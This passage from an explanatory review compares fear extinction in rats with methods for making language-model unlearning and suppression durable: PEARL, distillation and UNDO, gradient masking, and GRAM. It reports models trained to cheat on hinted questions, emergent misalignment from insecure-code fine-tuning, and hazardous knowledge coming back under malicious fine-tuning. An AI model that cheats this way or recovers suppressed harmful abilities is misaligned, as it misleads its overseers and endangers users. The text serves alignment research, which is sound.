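The reinstatement result is impressive because rats that had received more pairings ended up less afraid. The 30-day result is weaker. In *Corrigendum*, Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2021) corrected an error in the analysis and reported that the gradual group froze more on the day after extinction than at the end of extinction, while the standard group did not. So some of the gradual group's fear had come back within a day, even though it was low a month later. Kehoe and White had earlier weakened the outcome gradually for rabbits, and they also found spontaneous recovery between sessions.

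In *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested the idea more thoroughly in six experiments. Over three days they halved the shock repeatedly, from 0.8 milliamps to 0.1, before presenting the tone alone. When the experiments were pooled, 46 rats given gradual extinction showed less spontaneous recovery than 47 given standard extinction, by 0.89 standard deviations. The same weak shocks in a scrambled order did not protect against reinstatement, and dropping straight to the weakest shock did not protect against spontaneous recovery.

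But the advantage reversed when gradual extinction took place in a different chamber from the original learning or started three weeks after it. Rats in those conditions showed more spontaneous recovery than rats given standard extinction. This counts against copying the method for safety fine-tuning, which usually comes long after pretraining and in a different format.

Kennedy and colleagues don't describe their result as erasure either. They suggest that gradual extinction stores the new experience together with the old one, so the new experience interferes more effectively with recall of the fear. Neither team compared the rats' relearning of the fear with first-time learning in other rats.

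Unlearning in networks usually begins abruptly, because training works against the old answers from the first batch. In 2024, Kairan Zhao and colleagues made the process more gradual by dividing the examples to be forgotten into groups and unlearning one group after another, though each example was still unlearned abruptly. Spreading unlearning over many small requests isn't enough by itself to prevent recovery, since Xu and colleagues could fully reverse 100 such requests at low learning rates.

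To copy the rat experiments more closely, researchers could plant some facts in a model, then train it on a mix of old and new answers in which the old ones become steadily rarer. They would train a control model on the same number of old answers in scrambled order, then give both models a relearning test alongside a model that never learned the facts. The old and new answers should share one format, because models easily learn to keep two kinds of example apart, as Dubiński and colleagues showed with mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat.

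### Training a model to recover partway through

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), the most detailed recent attempt at lasting suppression in language models. It starts from the finding that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model that has learned only to begin answers well may not recover once an answer has gone wrong.

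PEARL builds on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the better ones more probable and the worse ones less probable. Each answer's score is

A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If one answer of four earns +1 and the others earn −1, the good answer scores 1.73 and each bad one −0.58. If all four earn +1, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing. This soon becomes a problem when suppression is going well, because a partly reformed model almost always behaves when it starts from a clean prompt.

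He and colleagues therefore make 50 attempts per prompt to collect bad answers from the model before treatment, then cut those answers off at random points. During training, the model has to continue some of these fragments as well as answer the clean prompts. The reward and weight updates apply only to the text the model adds, so it learns to recover from a bad beginning without learning to write one.

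He et al. first tested PEARL on cheating. They trained models on multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, that pointed to a wrong option. The cheating rate is the share of questions a model answers correctly without the hint but changes to the planted answer when the hint is there. Training raised this rate from 26.1% to 70.3% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They next applied several treatments, using 1,000 other questions with hints, then retrained each treated model on either cheating or 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples.

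| Treatment | Cheating after treatment | After 500 examples of cheating | After 2,000 examples of cheating | After unrelated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

PEARL held up best on this model, though its rate still rose from 2.0% to 21.8%. On Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, PEARL and ordinary fine-tuning were both at about 7.5% after 500 examples of cheating, and ordinary fine-tuning held up better after 2,000. He et al. attribute this to the hint, which gives ordinary fine-tuning something easy to aim at.

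The unrelated training itself reduced cheating. On Qwen3-4B, GRPO alone had failed badly, leaving a cheating rate of 74.8%, but training on the reasoning examples then lowered it to 5.2%. Practice at working through problems evidently discourages this kind of cheating, so the last column in the table probably understates how fragile the treatments are. Training the untreated cheating model on the same reasoning examples would show by how much.

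PEARL's advantage was much larger for the broad misbehaviour that can follow from training on insecure code. No hint triggers this misbehaviour, so He and colleagues treated the models with 500 general safety prompts. They then retrained the models on insecure code and counted misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions. They also trained the base model, which had never seen the insecure code before, in the same way.

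| Model | Before retraining | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.45% | 13.31% | 26.52% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.83% | 7.21% | 14.82% |
| GRPO | 3.15% | 4.30% | 6.28% |
| PEARL | 1.02% | 1.15% | 1.67% |

The base model is nearly the comparison model that so many studies lack. If PEARL had only removed the misbehaviour, the model should have relearned it about as fast as the base model learned it, reaching about 26%. The PEARL-trained model stayed below 2%, so PEARL must have added resistance. Even ordinary fine-tuning added some. The same pattern appeared in the image generators that relearned a digit more slowly than a model that had never seen the digit learned it.

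We still don't know whether any of the old misbehaviour remains hidden in the treated model. To find out, researchers would have to give the base model PEARL training with the same fragments. If the base model then resisted the insecure code better than the treated model, the treated model must have kept some of that misbehaviour. Researchers could also try the code-like system prompt that brought back some malicious answers in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment.

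GPT-4o-mini both rewarded the answers during PEARL's training and judged them afterwards, so the model might have learned to give answers that this particular judge rates well. He and colleagues therefore tried three other judges, none of which rated more than 1.4% of the PEARL model's answers misaligned. On 48 questions outside the original eight, PEARL's rate of misaligned answers went from 1.6% to 2.0% after 18,000 examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on corrected fragments, which uses the same bad beginnings as PEARL but no reinforcement learning, started slightly lower, at 1.2%, but rose to 12.5%, so a low rate straight after treatment is weak evidence that the effect will last.

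Reinforcement learning seems to account for most of the improvement. In a comparison without preliminary fine-tuning, GRPO with 24 answers per prompt reached 1.50% after 18,000 examples, and PEARL with the same number reached 0.12%. The fragments helped, but GRPO without them accounted for most of the drop from ordinary fine-tuning's 14.82%. This supports the earlier guess, drawn from counterconditioning, that a new response may last longer if the learner earns its reward by its own actions. The cheating experiment doesn't support it, since models trained with GRPO and with ordinary fine-tuning relapsed equally there.

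PEARL also resembles the experiments in which Bouton and colleagues scattered occasional pairings through extinction. Their rats learned that one pairing need not lead to more, much as a PEARL model learns that a bad beginning can have a good ending, and both relearn slowly. The parallel is an inference, but Bouton's explanation for the rats did not involve erasure, and PEARL may not need it either.

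In its standard form, PEARL needs up to three times as many generated answers as GRPO, plus the stored bad answers. It also needs a reliable way to recognise bad answers, which could be difficult when the misbehaviour is subtle.

### Copying the behaviour into fresh weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues showed that a model can match the outputs of one that never learned the target and still relearn the target unusually fast, because of what its old weights contain. To avoid this, they replace the old weights. They first apply an ordinary unlearning method, then train a randomly initialised network to copy the treated model's outputs, which is called distillation. The new network learns what the treated model does, but doesn't inherit the structure that the treated model keeps and doesn't use.

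In the language and arithmetic experiments, the distilled models always resisted relearning better than the treated models they copied, and some resisted it almost as well as a model trained without the target. The method depends on how well the first step suppresses the target. When RMU had only weakly suppressed multiplication and division, the treated model's outputs still carried enough of the skill for the distilled model to relearn it quickly.

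Full distillation takes a lot of compute, so they also tried a compromise called UNDO. They shrink the treated model's weights, add random noise, and then distill until the damaged network regains 95% of the treated model's performance on the material it should keep. As the damage increases, the compute needed for repair and the time needed to relearn the target rise in roughly equal proportion.

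The earlier two-weight network shows why partial damage can help. Halving its early weight from 2 to 1 raises the number of relearning steps from 5 to 15, closer to the 42 that the comparison network needs. In a large network, shrinking the weights this way also damages everything else the model has learned, and most of the extra work is repairing that damage.

In the two artificial tasks, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% as much computation and needed labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data. It also made hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B harder to bring back, but Lee, Foote and colleagues struggled to restore the model's general performance with the computing power they had. The added cost could be modest for a company that already distills its models to make them cheaper to run.

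### Giving the target its own part of the network

Unlike an experimenter working with rats, a developer can decide during pretraining where the target will be stored, then delete that part afterwards. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) does this with selective gradient masking, which reserves a small share of the weights in every layer for the target. Training texts about the target update only the reserved weights. When a text is clearly about something else, the reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Texts without a clear label update all the weights. At the end of training, the reserved weights are set to zero.

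Unlabelled texts about the target also mostly update the reserved weights, probably because those weights already handle the subject. In a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target, the remaining weights learned about as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000.

In a larger test, the researchers trained models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, with biology as the target. They then retrained each model until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything. The savings in the table are relative to strict filtering, which removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well as biology.

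| Method | Retraining steps | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Strict filtering | 350 | 0 |
| Filtering biology only | 325 | 0.07 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 0 |
| RMU | 50 | 0.86 |

By this test, masking is as close to removal as filtering is, and RMU is much further away. But masking also left the model slightly worse in general, which might slow any learning. To account for this, the researchers also retrained filtered models whose original training they had stopped early, at the same level of general performance. By the later stages, the masked model was relearning no more slowly than an equally weak model trained without the biology articles, so the result still looks like removal, with no extra resistance to relearning. Masking required about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

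These models are tiny by current standards. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method, GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), on models with up to 5 billion weights. GRAM adds a separate group of neurons, or module, for each sensitive subject, and freezes the general weights for some or all of the training on that subject. In the main experiment, a model with 800 million weights had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Each subject made up about 0.25% of the training text.

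Deleting a module removed the model's knowledge of the subject nearly as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and the resulting model resisted malicious fine-tuning about as well as a filtered one. When knowledge was unlearned with MaxEnt, a method for finished models, the same fine-tuning brought it back almost completely. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the work, describes MaxEnt as having "only suppressed the knowledge".

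LoRA did about as well as GRAM in the main experiment. Roland and colleagues trained the base model on filtered data and put the sensitive subjects in the add-ons, so deleting an add-on leaves a model that never learned that subject. Ren and colleagues' warning that unlearning with LoRA can't erase anything applies to knowledge already in the base model. GRAM did better than LoRA when several modules were active together, and it beat both LoRA and filtering when half of the training data had no labels.

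GRAM's main saving is that one training run can replace many. With four modules, a developer can switch subjects on or off in 16 combinations, and filtering would need a separate run for each. A company could keep the virology module for a vetted laboratory and delete it everywhere else. Anyone who obtained the full set of weights would also have the module, so the company has to delete it before release.

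Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predict text, not whether they can answer questions or carry out tasks. The gap between models trained with and without a subject widened with size, but only relative to a model trained on everything. In absolute terms, larger models were still better than smaller ones at predicting text on the deleted subjects. How to train a GRAM model to follow instructions remains an open question, and Anthropic has not used the method in its production models. Anthropic warns that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. The tendency to comply with harmful requests is probably one of them.
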